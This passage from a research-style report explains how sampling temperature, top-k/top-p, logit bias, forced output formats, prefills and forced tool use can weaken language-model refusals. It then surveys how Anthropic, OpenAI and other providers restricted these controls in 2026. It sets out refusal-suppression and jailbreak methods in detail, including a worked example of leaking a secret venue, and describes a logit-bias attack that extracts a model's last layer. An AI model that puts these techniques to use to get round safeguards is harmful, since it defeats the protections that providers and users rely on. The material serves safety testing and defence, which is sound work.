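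| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Raising the temperature weakened refusals in every model, but the effect was far smaller than in the toy example. On average, 91.9% of answers at temperature 2 were still refusals. If the remaining 8.1% had been coherent answers spread evenly over the prompts, ten tries per prompt would have produced at least one coherent answer for 57% of prompts. The measured shares are much lower, partly because some of the non-refusals were garbled text and partly because they clustered on certain prompts.

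These figures aren't attack success rates, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and an answer that doesn't refuse may still be unhelpful.

High temperature can also make the text incoherent before it helps an attacker. With the default top-p setting, 70.5% of Llama 3.1's answers were degenerate at temperature 1.5, and nearly all were at temperature 2. Howard and colleagues had to use a different method of discarding unlikely tokens to get coherent answers.

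Changing the temperature can turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label varied between seeds at the same temperature rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

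Yet full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some of the more random answers were too incoherent to count as help. Individual requests can become less predictable even when the average stays the same or falls, and an attacker who can retry needs only one usable answer. The instability was greatest where the rules are unclear. On Llama 3.1, 89% of requests about copyrighted material had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

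*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two reasoning models with added safety training and found that average attack success did rise with temperature. It rose sharply above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, the harder of two request sets. Larsen used plain requests, which models refuse with more confidence. A disguised request probably leaves a smaller gap between the probabilities of refusing and answering, so the same increase in randomness more often produces an answer.

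### Top-k, top-p and the jailbreak oracle

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, investigated whether a model could produce a harmful answer under given sampling settings, not how often it would. They call a program that can answer this question a "jailbreak oracle". Their program first draws ten ordinary answers. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible answers for up to ten minutes, starting with the most promising-looking branches.

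On Llama 3.1 8B, the search found a harmful answer for 24.2% of 128 requests under the model's default top-p of 0.9. With top-k set to 5, 10 or 20, it found one for more than 90%. For 30 of the requests, it found no harmful answer under the default but found one under every alternative setting. Lin and colleagues see this as support for Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that developers fit safety training too closely to the default settings.

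Much of the gap may have a simpler explanation. When the model is confident in a refusal, top-p removes the alternatives, while top-k always keeps k − 1 of them. In the party bot example, a top-p of 0.9 removes "The" completely, so no search can find a leak. A top-k of 2 keeps "The" at its original 1.8%, so a leak is possible but no more likely than under plain sampling.

How rare an answer the search will accept also matters. It accepts an answer of n tokens only if

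P(answer) ≥ ε × L_n,

where L_n is the average probability of the exact first n tokens of a typical answer, and ε is 10⁻⁴ in the main tests. Lin and colleagues liken this to a harmful answer that might turn up once in 10,000 generations. But any particular long text is improbable. If a typical 20-token opening had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing word for word, the search would accept a harmful one with a chance of one in ten billion. Many similar harmful answers may exist, and their probabilities add up, but the discovery rate doesn't reveal the total.

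Random sampling at the default settings gives a better idea of the everyday risk. With the same amount of computation as the search, it found harmful answers to 11.7% of the requests, about half the search's 24.2%. The search's figure is a minimum, because the search ran out of time on 69.5% of requests.

The choice of judge adds some doubt. Lin and colleagues compared five judge configurations and chose a three-billion-parameter model because it gave the highest discovery rate. A judge can produce a higher rate by correctly flagging more harmful answers or by wrongly flagging more harmless ones.

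The over-90% figure therefore shows that harmful continuations can still be reached when low-probability tokens stay available. A user who switches to top-k won't necessarily get harmful answers 90% of the time. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* measured sampled answers and found that top-k and top-p both had milder effects than temperature.

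### How a format can fix the answer's words

In structured output, the caller's format usually allows many tokens, as when any number or sentence is valid. But a format can also require exact words. If it allows only one token at some point, that token's probability after masking is 1, whatever logit the model gave it.

Suppose the party bot's software must return a record whose first entry begins "The venue is" and then continues freely. The software masks "Sorry" and every other alternative until the bot has produced those three words. It then lifts the restriction, and the bot continues from

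P(next token | request, "The venue is").

As after a prefill, the bot can still write "a surprise", but it has lost its usual way of refusing.

With a forced format, the caller puts the words in the format instead of in a prefilled assistant message. Rejecting unfinished assistant messages therefore doesn't block them, and a filter that checks only the conversation won't detect them. Unlike a prefill, a format can also force specific words later in the answer, after the model has written some text of its own.

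In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 13 commercial and open-weight models. They found that an answer format imposed by the caller could lead the models to give harmful answers at high rates, including more than 90% on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when no filter inspected the format. Their most effective method also disguised the request, so the rates do not show how much fixing words in the answer contributed on its own.

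In principle, a format could ban words instead of requiring them. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to exclude refusals this way, one token at a time. They point out that the two open-source programs it was meant for don't support the kind of pattern it needs, and it would be slow even if they did. Excluding refusals one by one is also difficult because, as with the party bot, they can open in many ways.

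### What a commercial interface permits

Zhang and colleagues accessed commercial models through their public interfaces. The suppression and sampling experiments all used open-weight models, where the researchers could change any logit at any step. Users of commercial models have less control, and how much they have depends on the provider's limits.

If an interface accepts biases from −B to B, a caller can narrow the gap between one refusal token and one agreement token by at most 2B. The one-billion-parameter Llama has a gap of 12.7, which makes the odds of refusing about 330,000 to 1. With a limit of 5, lowering the refusal token would cut those odds to about 2,200 to 1, and raising the agreement token as well would cut them to about 15 to 1. OpenAI's limit of 100 is far larger than any median gap Li and Liu measured, so it would not restrict a caller.

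A cap on how many tokens a caller can bias matters more, because refusals take many forms and each word can have several tokens. In the four-opening example, a caller limited to two bans would get the venue 12.6% of the time instead of 70%.

Dam and colleagues point out that a bias set through a commercial interface applies to the whole answer. Their own experiment depended on banning a token at one position, so a caller could not reproduce it with an ordinary logit bias. Vulmine's bans also covered only a short stretch of the answer. A caller could imitate this by stopping after a few tokens, lifting the ban and asking the model to continue, but this works only if the interface accepts unfinished answers, in which case a prefill would be simpler.

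Some interfaces report the most likely next tokens and their probabilities, which would show a caller which refusal comes next after each ban. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) combined these reports with logit bias to extract hidden information about commercial models. After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top probabilities it reports. When an interface offered logit bias but reported no probabilities, the researchers could still recover a model's logits by repeatedly adjusting the bias and observing which token came out, though this took more queries. Callers can therefore still find the right bans when probabilities are hidden, but with more effort.

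There is very little evidence on logit bias alone. None of these studies tested logit bias on a current commercial model without a forced opening and compared it with the same number of plain requests. The 95.7% from Vulmine and the 89% to 95% from Rachidy and colleagues come from older or smaller open-weight models and include a forced opening, so any estimate for a commercial model is a guess. Refusals vary, which suggests that a short list of bans would be much less effective than a prefill. A long list might be more effective, but it would also degrade the answer, and a provider's output classifier could still block any harmful text.

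## How Anthropic withdrew prefill and other controls in 2026

From February to November 2026, Anthropic removed several of these controls from its newer models. It stopped accepting prefills, then non-default sampling settings, then instructions that force a model to use a tool. It also began checking whether a caller had edited a conversation before sending back the model's earlier reasoning.

Anthropic's models come in lines called Opus, Sonnet, Haiku, Fable and Mythos, with a number for each generation. Only approved organisations can use the Mythos models. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and the detail for 21 October from its *Model deprecations*.

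| Date | Release | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | API update | Callers can prefill answers when the model has tools |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Rejects prefills |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Rejects sampling settings other than the defaults |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Rejects prefills, and callers can't turn its reasoning off |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Rejects forced tool use, and checks the history before earlier reasoning for new accounts |
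| 21 October 2026 | New API version | Removes sampling settings for every model |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Checks the history for every account |

### The end of prefill

In January 2025, Anthropic was still extending prefill, which its prompting guide recommended. Callers could now use it with tools, which are functions a model can call, such as a weather lookup. Anthropic did not support prefill when a model reasoned at length before answering.

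Opus 4.6 was the first model to reject prefills. The release notes cover the change in one short sentence and give no reason. A week earlier, Anthropic had moved structured outputs out of beta, so developers who used prefills to get JSON already had a supported alternative.

Sonnet 4.6 most likely rejected prefills from its launch on 17 February, although the launch entry does not mention them. Anthropic tells developers that support ended "starting with Claude 4.6 models", which includes Sonnet. It also lists Sonnet 4.6 among the models that return an error, and its *Migration guide* describes the rejection in Sonnet 5 as unchanged from Sonnet 4.6. These statements don't establish that the change came on launch day, but by mid-March a developer, jcbjoe, had reported the error in *Tool calls fail on Claude 4.6 models*.

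As of early December 2026, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 still accept a prefill on the platforms that Anthropic runs. Sonnet 4.5 did too until Anthropic retired it on 30 November. Anthropic plans to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Its promise to keep Haiku 4.5 available expired on 15 October, but it has not announced a retirement date and gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model.

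Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, both companies still offer Sonnet 4, one of the older models that accept prefills.

### What the API blocks and what it still accepts

Anthropic's newer models return an error if the message list ends with an assistant message, with the explanation that "the conversation must end with a user message". They still accept assistant messages elsewhere in the list.

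Anthropic could not easily block those earlier messages too. A caller normally sends the whole conversation with every request, including the model's previous answers, so an ordinary chat contains many assistant messages. Developers also write some themselves, as examples of good answers. In November, Anthropic began testing an option that keeps the conversation on its own server. This could help a provider tell the model's real messages from invented ones, but callers don't have to use it, and Anthropic presents it as a way to send smaller requests and get faster replies.

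Suppose a guest invents an earlier exchange in which the party bot gave away the venue of a different party, then asks about this one. The bot starts a new message, so it can still open with "Sorry". No invented message can guarantee the opening as a prefill does. If the invented exchange cut the logit gap between "Sorry" and "The" from 4 to 2 (the size of the cut is made up for this example), the bot would open with "The" 11.9% of the time and reveal the venue in 8.3% of answers, compared with 70% if "The" were prefilled.

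Blocking prefills therefore removes the stronger method but not the weaker one. It is hard to say how much weaker the remaining method is on current Claude models. Opus 4.6 scored zero in Do's test only because the interface rejected the prefill, so the score does not show how the model would respond to invented messages followed by a user message.

Models sometimes detect that they did not write a message attributed to them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted answers that went against a model's usual preferences and asked whether it had written them. Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions and never flagged a genuine answer. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning the inserted one. Style mismatches mainly affected whether a model flagged the text as foreign, while preference mismatches mainly affected whether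 it returned to its usual answer.

These were choices between two options, not responses to harmful requests, so the rates can't be applied to refusals. In longer tasks, whether a model disowned inserted messages depended heavily on the set of examples and on hidden formatting differences. The effect of an invented message may vary widely between settings.

### Sampling settings

Anthropic mentioned breaking changes in its April release notes for Opus 4.7 but did not list them. In the 28 May entry for Opus 4.8, it spelled out that both models return an error if the caller sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a post on a developer forum, lists this restriction among several problems its author had not expected from the announcement.

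Anthropic extended the rule in August by removing the settings from version 1.0 of its Python library, along with the old completions interface, and in October by removing them from the new version of the API. Callers who stay on an older API version can still change the settings for models before the 4.7 generation, such as Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April, is an exception and rejects them.

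The ban on changing temperature takes little away from an attacker. Anthropic's default of 1 was already the highest value its API accepted, so callers could only lower it. When a model is likely to refuse, lowering the temperature makes it even less likely to begin its response any other way. The caller can still repeat a request at the default settings.

Fixing top-p may protect refusals more than fixing the temperature does. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 and told developers how to change it back. At 0.99, if refusal openings together have more than 99% of the probability, the software discards every other opening, so repeated tries will never produce one. Raising top-p would bring those openings back. If the newer models keep the 0.99 default, their callers can no longer do this.

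This would make no difference to the party bot. "Sorry" has 98.2% of the probability, so "The" stays available and the bot still reveals the venue in 1.3% of answers. The protection applies only where the model already gives refusal an even higher probability, and only to tokens the model generates.

Lowering top-p or temperature can make refusals more consistent, but developers can no longer use these settings for that purpose. Anthropic advises them to leave the settings out and guide the model with the prompt, but a prompt can't set a limit on how unlikely a token may be.

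### Forced tool use and reasoning that callers can't turn off

A developer who gives a model tools can usually let it decide whether to call one. Forced tool use makes the model call a tool, either a specific one the developer names or any of those provided. Anthropic dropped this option with Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and with Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 later that month.

The option matters for refusals because a model that must call a tool can't reply with an ordinary apology. If a caller forces the party bot to use a tool that sends a guest an address, the bot has to fill in the address field, though it could still write "not available" there. This follows from how the control works and not from a test on Claude, so the size of the effect is unknown.

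Anthropic recommends replacing forced tool use with "strict" tools, which guarantee that any call the model makes has the right format. The model can still answer without calling a tool, so the developer has to explain in the prompt when to call one. A request can include at most 20 strict tools.

Anthropic also limited callers' control over whether the model reasons before it answers. Callers can't turn reasoning off on Fable 5 or, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, on Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 still lets callers skip the reasoning before an answer, except at its two highest effort levels. Struppek and colleagues found that skipping reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B much less safe but made DeepSeek-R1 safer on plain requests. Keeping reasoning on could therefore protect Claude's refusals, but results from other models can't establish that it does.

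### Checks on earlier reasoning

The API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks". The caller can't read a block but sends it back with the next request so the model can use its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some callers had got Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning inside a block by editing the conversation that preceded it.

To prevent this, the API checks whether anything before the block (the developer's instructions, the list of tools or the earlier messages) has changed since the model wrote it. If it has, the request fails. The caller can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, in which case the model answers without its earlier reasoning.

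Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 apply this rule to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 apply the rule to every account.

A second restriction ties reasoning to the account that produced it. If a request to Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 includes a thinking block produced by an unlinked account, the API removes the block and lets the request continue. A third restriction limits which models can read one another's reasoning. For example, Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Fable or Mythos models.

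These rules make it harder to combine Claude's real reasoning with an invented history, but they don't verify the rest of the conversation, so a caller can still invent the history. The caller can edit an earlier assistant message and have the thinking blocks removed, and if the conversation never contained thinking blocks, the API has nothing to compare.

### Stated and unstated reasons

Anthropic says the comparison with earlier messages in its reasoning checks is meant to hinder distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. It says that distillers use thousands of fake accounts and that the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

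The account rule is partly meant to protect privacy, because reasoning can contain private information that someone who receives a shared or leaked transcript should not be able to extract. The rule also makes it harder for distillers to move transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. Anthropic also mentions that it can reuse stored computation more often when histories are unedited, which lowers costs and response times.

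Anthropic says it dropped prefill because models have become more capable and follow instructions better, so most uses no longer need it. In its migration advice, it tells developers who used prefill to get past "unnecessary refusals" that Claude is now better at judging when to refuse. The advice does not mention attacks.

Security may have been one reason Anthropic withdrew prefill, since researchers had published high success rates for prefill attacks on Claude since 2024. But Anthropic probably didn't see an urgent weakness, because it left prefill working on older models, including Sonnet 4.5 for almost ten months after Opus 4.6 came out. It may also have wanted to avoid breaking its customers' software. Anthropic openly cited abuse when it changed how thinking blocks work, which suggests it would have done the same for prefill if abuse had been the main reason.

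Another possible reason is that prefill works poorly with models that reason before answering. Anthropic already disallowed the combination in 2025. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.6 answers without reasoning by default and still rejects prefills. Blocking prefill stops the attack whatever the motive, but if a company does so because few customers need the feature, that doesn't show that its newer models would resist the attack.

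Sampling settings fall under Anthropic's general description of deprecated parameters as ones that "no longer apply to current models". Anthropic also adds a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as AI-generated, to the output of several models, and warns that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry it if the caller changed the sampling settings. Fixed settings avoid that problem, but this may not be why Anthropic withdrew the controls, because the release notes first mention the watermark in September, months after Opus 4.7 rejected the settings.

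Anthropic offers alternatives to forced tool use in its release notes and migration guides, but no reason for removing it.

### How well the replacements work

Anthropic's advice covers five former uses of prefill. The last column of the table is based on how each feature works, not on test results.

| Former use | Recommended replacement | How well it serves the old use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a format such as JSON | Structured outputs | Better, because it controls the whole answer and not only the start |
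| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt, with code to remove any introduction that remains | Usually adequate, but not guaranteed |
| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clear request in the user's message | No way to override the model if it still refuses |
| Resuming an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes where the answer stopped and asks for the rest | Less exact, because the model starts a new message and may repeat or reword the join |
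| Adding reminders to a long conversation | Reminders in the user's messages | About as good |

For classification, Anthropic also suggests a tool with a fixed list of labels. This worked better before September because developers could still force the model to call the tool. Models without forced tool use may reply in prose instead, so structured outputs are now the safer choice.

After the ban, Anthropic added another way to replace prefilled reminders. Since May, some models have accepted system messages partway through a conversation, and in September Anthropic began testing system messages that apply to a single turn.

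Moving developers to structured outputs also changes what defenders should check, because some formats can force specific words into the answer, as a prefill does. How exposed Claude is depends on which formats Anthropic accepts and what its classifiers examine.

### Broken software

In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had given "no deprecation period" and pointed out that a developer may have prefills scattered across a large program. ProAndMax wrote a small add-on that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the answer with those words. Programs then run without an error, but the model may not follow the instruction. A program that adds the model's reply to an opening brace to form a JSON record could fail if the model writes a sentence instead.

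The complaint is fair for anyone who wanted to move to Opus 4.6 immediately. Software that stayed on an older model kept working, so developers had until that model's retirement to switch, though Anthropic did not describe this as a transition period. For Sonnet 4.5, the period ended when Anthropic retired the model in November.

The ban also broke software whose developers had never meant to use prefill. Frameworks for building AI agents keep a record of the conversation and send it to the model after each step, and some of these records ended with an assistant message. Older Claude models continued from that message as if it were a prefill, but newer ones reject the whole request. For jcbjoe, tool calls failed in Pipecat, a framework for voice assistants, and the suggested workaround was to add a blank user message at the end of the conversation.

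Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes the same fix in another agent framework. Agno reported silent failures and malformed requests, and since April its framework has automatically added a user message. Mastra's *PrefillErrorHandler* instead retries a request after Claude rejects it.

These fixes make the request valid but do not restore prefill, because the model then starts a new turn. If a framework adds the user message to a request intended to contain a prefill without notifying the tester, the tester could record a low success rate for an attack that the model never received.

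The reasoning checks created different work for developers, because some common edits to a conversation can now invalidate later thinking blocks. Many applications shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary, which programmers call compaction. Others insert reminders into earlier turns or change the list of tools partway through. Anthropic has built alternatives, including its own compaction feature, but many are still in beta. It advises developers to remove thinking blocks only as a temporary measure, because the model may then write many more tokens.

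### What outside testers lost

Safety researchers use prefill for more than attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that studies of alignment and of methods for controlling untrusted AI systems often insert text as if the model had written it. For example, a researcher can start an answer with a harmful step and see whether the model continues or corrects itself. Wang and colleagues do not report losing access, but under the ban, an outside researcher using the ordinary API can't run this test on Claude Opus 4.6 or any later Claude model if the inserted text has to be the start of the answer.

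Researchers can still insert complete messages earlier in the conversation, which is enough for some studies. The newer models limit this too when the conversation includes the model's own reasoning, because an edit before a thinking block causes an error or removes the block. A study of how a model reacts to altered history would then have to omit the original reasoning.

The ban also prevents outsiders from directly comparing generations of models. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested prefill attacks on models up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the same test on Opus 4.6 would return only errors. Outsiders can confirm that the interface blocks the attack, but not whether the models' training has improved. Once Opus 4.5 retires in January, Haiku 4.5 will be the only model on Anthropic's own platforms that they can test this way.

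Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for ongoing and comparative studies. It has invited researchers to apply for continued access to some retired models, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, through its External Researcher Access Program. This access can help them check older results, but it doesn't let anyone prefill a newer model.

Prefill tests were already becoming harder to interpret, however. If a model notices that someone else wrote the start of its answer, it may react differently than if it had written those words itself. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track how well their newest models can notice this, and Anthropic is now best placed to do so for Claude.

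## What OpenAI and other providers restrict or still allow

In 2024, about two years before Anthropic withdrew prefill, OpenAI restricted logit bias to stop people from stealing parts of its models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes the attack, unrelated to refusals, that prompted the change.

### How logit bias leaked part of a model

A model's last layer turns its internal state, a list of h numbers, into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The layer is a grid of fixed numbers, W, and

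logits = W × internal state.

The vocabulary is much larger than h, the model's width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h is between 4,096 and 8,192 in the first Llama models. Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same few thousand columns of W. If a caller collects the logits for more than h different prompts, any further list is a mixture of earlier ones, so the number of independent lists gives h. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, this method estimated the width to within one of its true value, 2,048. The same lists also give W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

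Commercial interfaces did not return every logit. OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but callers could use logit bias to change which tokens those were. Suppose "The" is too unlikely to appear in the party bot's top five. After the caller adds 10 to its logit, "The" appears in the list with a log probability 6 higher than that of "Sorry". Subtracting the 10 shows that the original logit of "The" was 4 lower than that of "Sorry". A caller could work out the logits of four new tokens per request this way.

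With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The attack recovers only one layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to the rest of the model.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top probabilities it reports, which reduced the risk of model theft. The bias still affected which tokens the model chose, so a caller who banned "Sorry" to avoid a refusal would get the same answers as before the change.

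The researchers had proposed several other changes. The last column of the table follows from how logit bias works, not from tests.

| Change to the interface | Theft of the last layer | Suppression of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep bias out of the reported probabilities | Costs more | Still possible |
| Allow bias or reported probabilities in a request, but not both | Costs about ten times more | Still possible, with less feedback for the caller |
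| Replace bias with a list of forbidden tokens | Stops this attack | Callers can still ban tokens but can't favour them |
| Remove logit bias | Stops this attack | Callers can neither ban nor favour tokens |

Removing logit bias is the only measure that deals with both risks, but developers would lose a way to constrain a model's output or imitate the effect of fine-tuning. Removal also might not end the leak, because the researchers warn that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings could reveal logits too. A provider could therefore have a reason unrelated to refusals for restricting sampling settings.

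### OpenAI's current limits

OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface over the older Chat Completions for new projects. *Create chat completion*, the reference for the older interface, still lists logit bias, temperature and top-p, along with an option to report up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. But OpenAI warns that support differs between models, particularly for the newer reasoning models, and does not list which models accept logit bias.

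At the time of the theft research, a caller could bias at most 300 tokens per request. That would be enough to ban 75 words if each word needed four tokens to cover its capitalised forms and spacing. Most refusals open in one of a few ways, so this limit might not constrain a caller who had studied a model's refusals. The current reference gives no limit on the number of tokens.

OpenAI is clearer about sampling settings. As of 25 November 2026, its *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and reported probabilities from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Developers can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those models never accept the settings. LiteLLM, whose software sends requests to many providers in one format, reports that OpenAI rejects GPT-6 Astra requests that set a temperature.

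GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna let callers turn reasoning off, and OpenAI's guide implies that they accept sampling settings when it is off. A caller who wants a higher temperature must therefore skip reasoning. Skipping it made GPT-OSS-120B much less safe, but the GPT-6 models may behave differently. The guide gives no reason for the restriction, and it doesn't cover logit bias or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

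OpenAI has probably ended raw text completion. In 2023, it labelled the interface "legacy" and had no plans to release new models on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the last three models named on the interface's reference page. The reference page still named them in early November, but by 18 November OpenAI had removed them from its list of upcoming retirements, which suggests they shut down on schedule.

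OpenAI's reference for the Responses interface describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". OpenAI therefore treats them as history, but the description doesn't settle whether the model would continue an assistant message at the end of a request.

Developers' reports mostly suggest that the model would not continue directly from supplied text. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, the model always starts a new message. It may repeat the supplied text or happen to carry on from it, as the original GPT-4 usually did. In another thread, *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, a developer supplied an opening bracket, and GPT-4o repeated it at the start of its answer. GPT-4o also started afresh in Do's sample answer.

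One report suggests that OpenAI models can continue a partly written message. In *fix bug when resuming generation with OpenAI models*, RaoulDrake proposed this feature for Guidance, a library that constrains what models write. Another developer replied that OpenAI prohibits it, and RaoulDrake then posted an example in which the model completed a sentence with "Paris". But a model can supply an obvious missing word at the start of a new message, so the example doesn't prove that the model continued the old one. None of these posts is an official statement, and OpenAI could have changed the behaviour since.

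OpenAI still lets callers control answers in other ways. The GPT-6 models support structured output, and according to the Chat Completions reference, callers can force a model to use a tool. But GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through the Responses API, so the Chat Completions reference does not establish that callers can force it to use one.

### Prefill elsewhere

Several other providers offer prefill. The French AI company Mistral recommends it in *Prefix Use Cases* for role-play, shortening prompts and keeping answers in one language. In one example, a three-word French prefill replaces a system prompt that told the model to answer as a French-speaking pirate. Mistral also notes that prefill can make a model answer where it would normally refuse.

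DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes a similar feature, which callers reach through a separate web address. It requires them to mark the final assistant message as a prefix, not just to end the request with an assistant message. DeepSeek documented this in November 2025, before its V4 models, so the rules may have changed.

DeepSeek handles sampling settings differently from OpenAI. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains that a caller can set temperature or top-p on a request that uses reasoning, but the setting has no effect. DeepSeek returns no error because an error could break existing software. A researcher who compared two temperatures on such requests would find no real difference and might wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't affect refusals.

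Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models, offers prefill for every text model it runs. In *Assistant Message Prefilling*, Groq recommends it for skipping introductions, enforcing formats and keeping conversations consistent. Groq's API reference lists logit bias and reported probabilities as not yet supported by any model, so callers can write the start of an answer but can't ban tokens. OpenAI lists logit bias but probably doesn't continue a prefill.

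Among other hosts, SiliconFlow offers a prefix setting for its large language models, and Huawei Cloud supports prefix completion through its own interface and one that follows OpenAI's format. Nebius, a cloud company, did not continue final assistant messages in its chat interface when a user requested the feature in *Ability to continue last message in /chat/completions / prefill response*. It marked the request as under review.

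There is less evidence about Google. It offered logit bias before the theft research, but a 2025 reply in the developer forum thread *We need a logit_bias parameter* treated logit bias for the Gemini interface as a feature request. Do's test did not show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the supplied text.

Amazon Bedrock offers models from several companies, so its rules can differ by model. Do found that Bedrock rejected prefills for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, and Agno reports the same for Claude 4.6 and later. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* shows that Bedrock also sells that model through API endpoints that use OpenAI's format, but we can't tell from the format which settings Amazon accepts.

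The table puts these positions together. "Unclear" means that the documents and reports described here do not settle the point.

| Provider | Date of evidence | Prefill | Logit bias | Sampling settings | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Probably not continued | Listed, but support varies by model | Not accepted when the model reasons | Model theft, for the 2024 change to logit bias; none for sampling |
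| Anthropic | December 2026 | Rejected by Claude 4.6 and later | Apparently not offered, according to a forum post | Defaults only, from Opus 4.7 | Newer models need prefill less |
| Google (Gemini) | 2025 and April 2026 | Unclear | Still a feature request in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral | Undated | Accepted | Unclear | Unclear | Prefill helps with language, prompt length, role-play and resisting jailbreaks |
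| DeepSeek | November 2025 for prefill, mid-2026 for sampling | Accepted as a beta feature | Unclear | No effect when the model reasons | Compatibility, for ignoring settings without an error |
| Groq | Undated | Accepted for all text models | Not supported | Unclear | Prefill helps with format, brevity and consistency |
| Amazon Bedrock | April 2026 | Rejected for the models named above | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
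| SiliconFlow | Undated | Accepted | Unclear | Unclear | Prefill helps with instructions and formats |
| Huawei Cloud | August 2026 | Accepted | Unclear | Unclear | Prefill helps with code, writing, chat and email |

### How far a restriction reaches

Restrictions can vary by model and by the route a request takes, but the developer of a closed model can enforce one nearly everywhere the model is offered. Agno found that newer Claude models reject prefills whether the request goes through Anthropic, Amazon or Google.

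For an open-weight model, each host sets its own rules, and people who run the model themselves can ignore them. Amazon rejected prefills for one Llama model, while Groq uses a larger Llama model in its prefill instructions.

A host can treat the same model differently on different interfaces. The user who wanted prefill on Nebius pointed out that its raw completions interface already allowed it for text models. Models that also take images lacked this option because Nebius offered them only through chat. Blocking prefill in chat therefore protects little if the same host also lets callers write the whole transcript.

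Many requests also pass through a reseller or a gateway, which is software that translates between providers' formats. Some of these services forward prefills. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supported. The provider's own rules still apply, so a newer Claude model would reject a forwarded prefill.

Some services change the request before it reaches the model. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, removes certain reasoning and caching fields when a provider doesn't support them. Bifrost, a gateway, can convert a raw text-completion request into a chat request for Groq. If the conversion puts the caller's transcript inside a user message, the model starts a new answer, and the caller can no longer control how it begins.

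Such a change, like Agno's extra user message, can lead a tester to measure an attack that never reached the model. The tester may not learn of the problem from the documentation. Bifrost's documentation lists Groq as supporting all of OpenAI's standard chat settings, but Groq's own reference lists logit bias as unsupported.

Before measuring refusals, a tester can use harmless text to check whether prefills and word bans take effect. To check a prefill, the tester can supply half of an unusual sentence and see over several tries whether the model continues it or starts again. To check a ban, the tester can forbid a common word in a harmless answer and see whether it disappears. The result holds only for that model, host and interface on that date.

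### The case for keeping the controls

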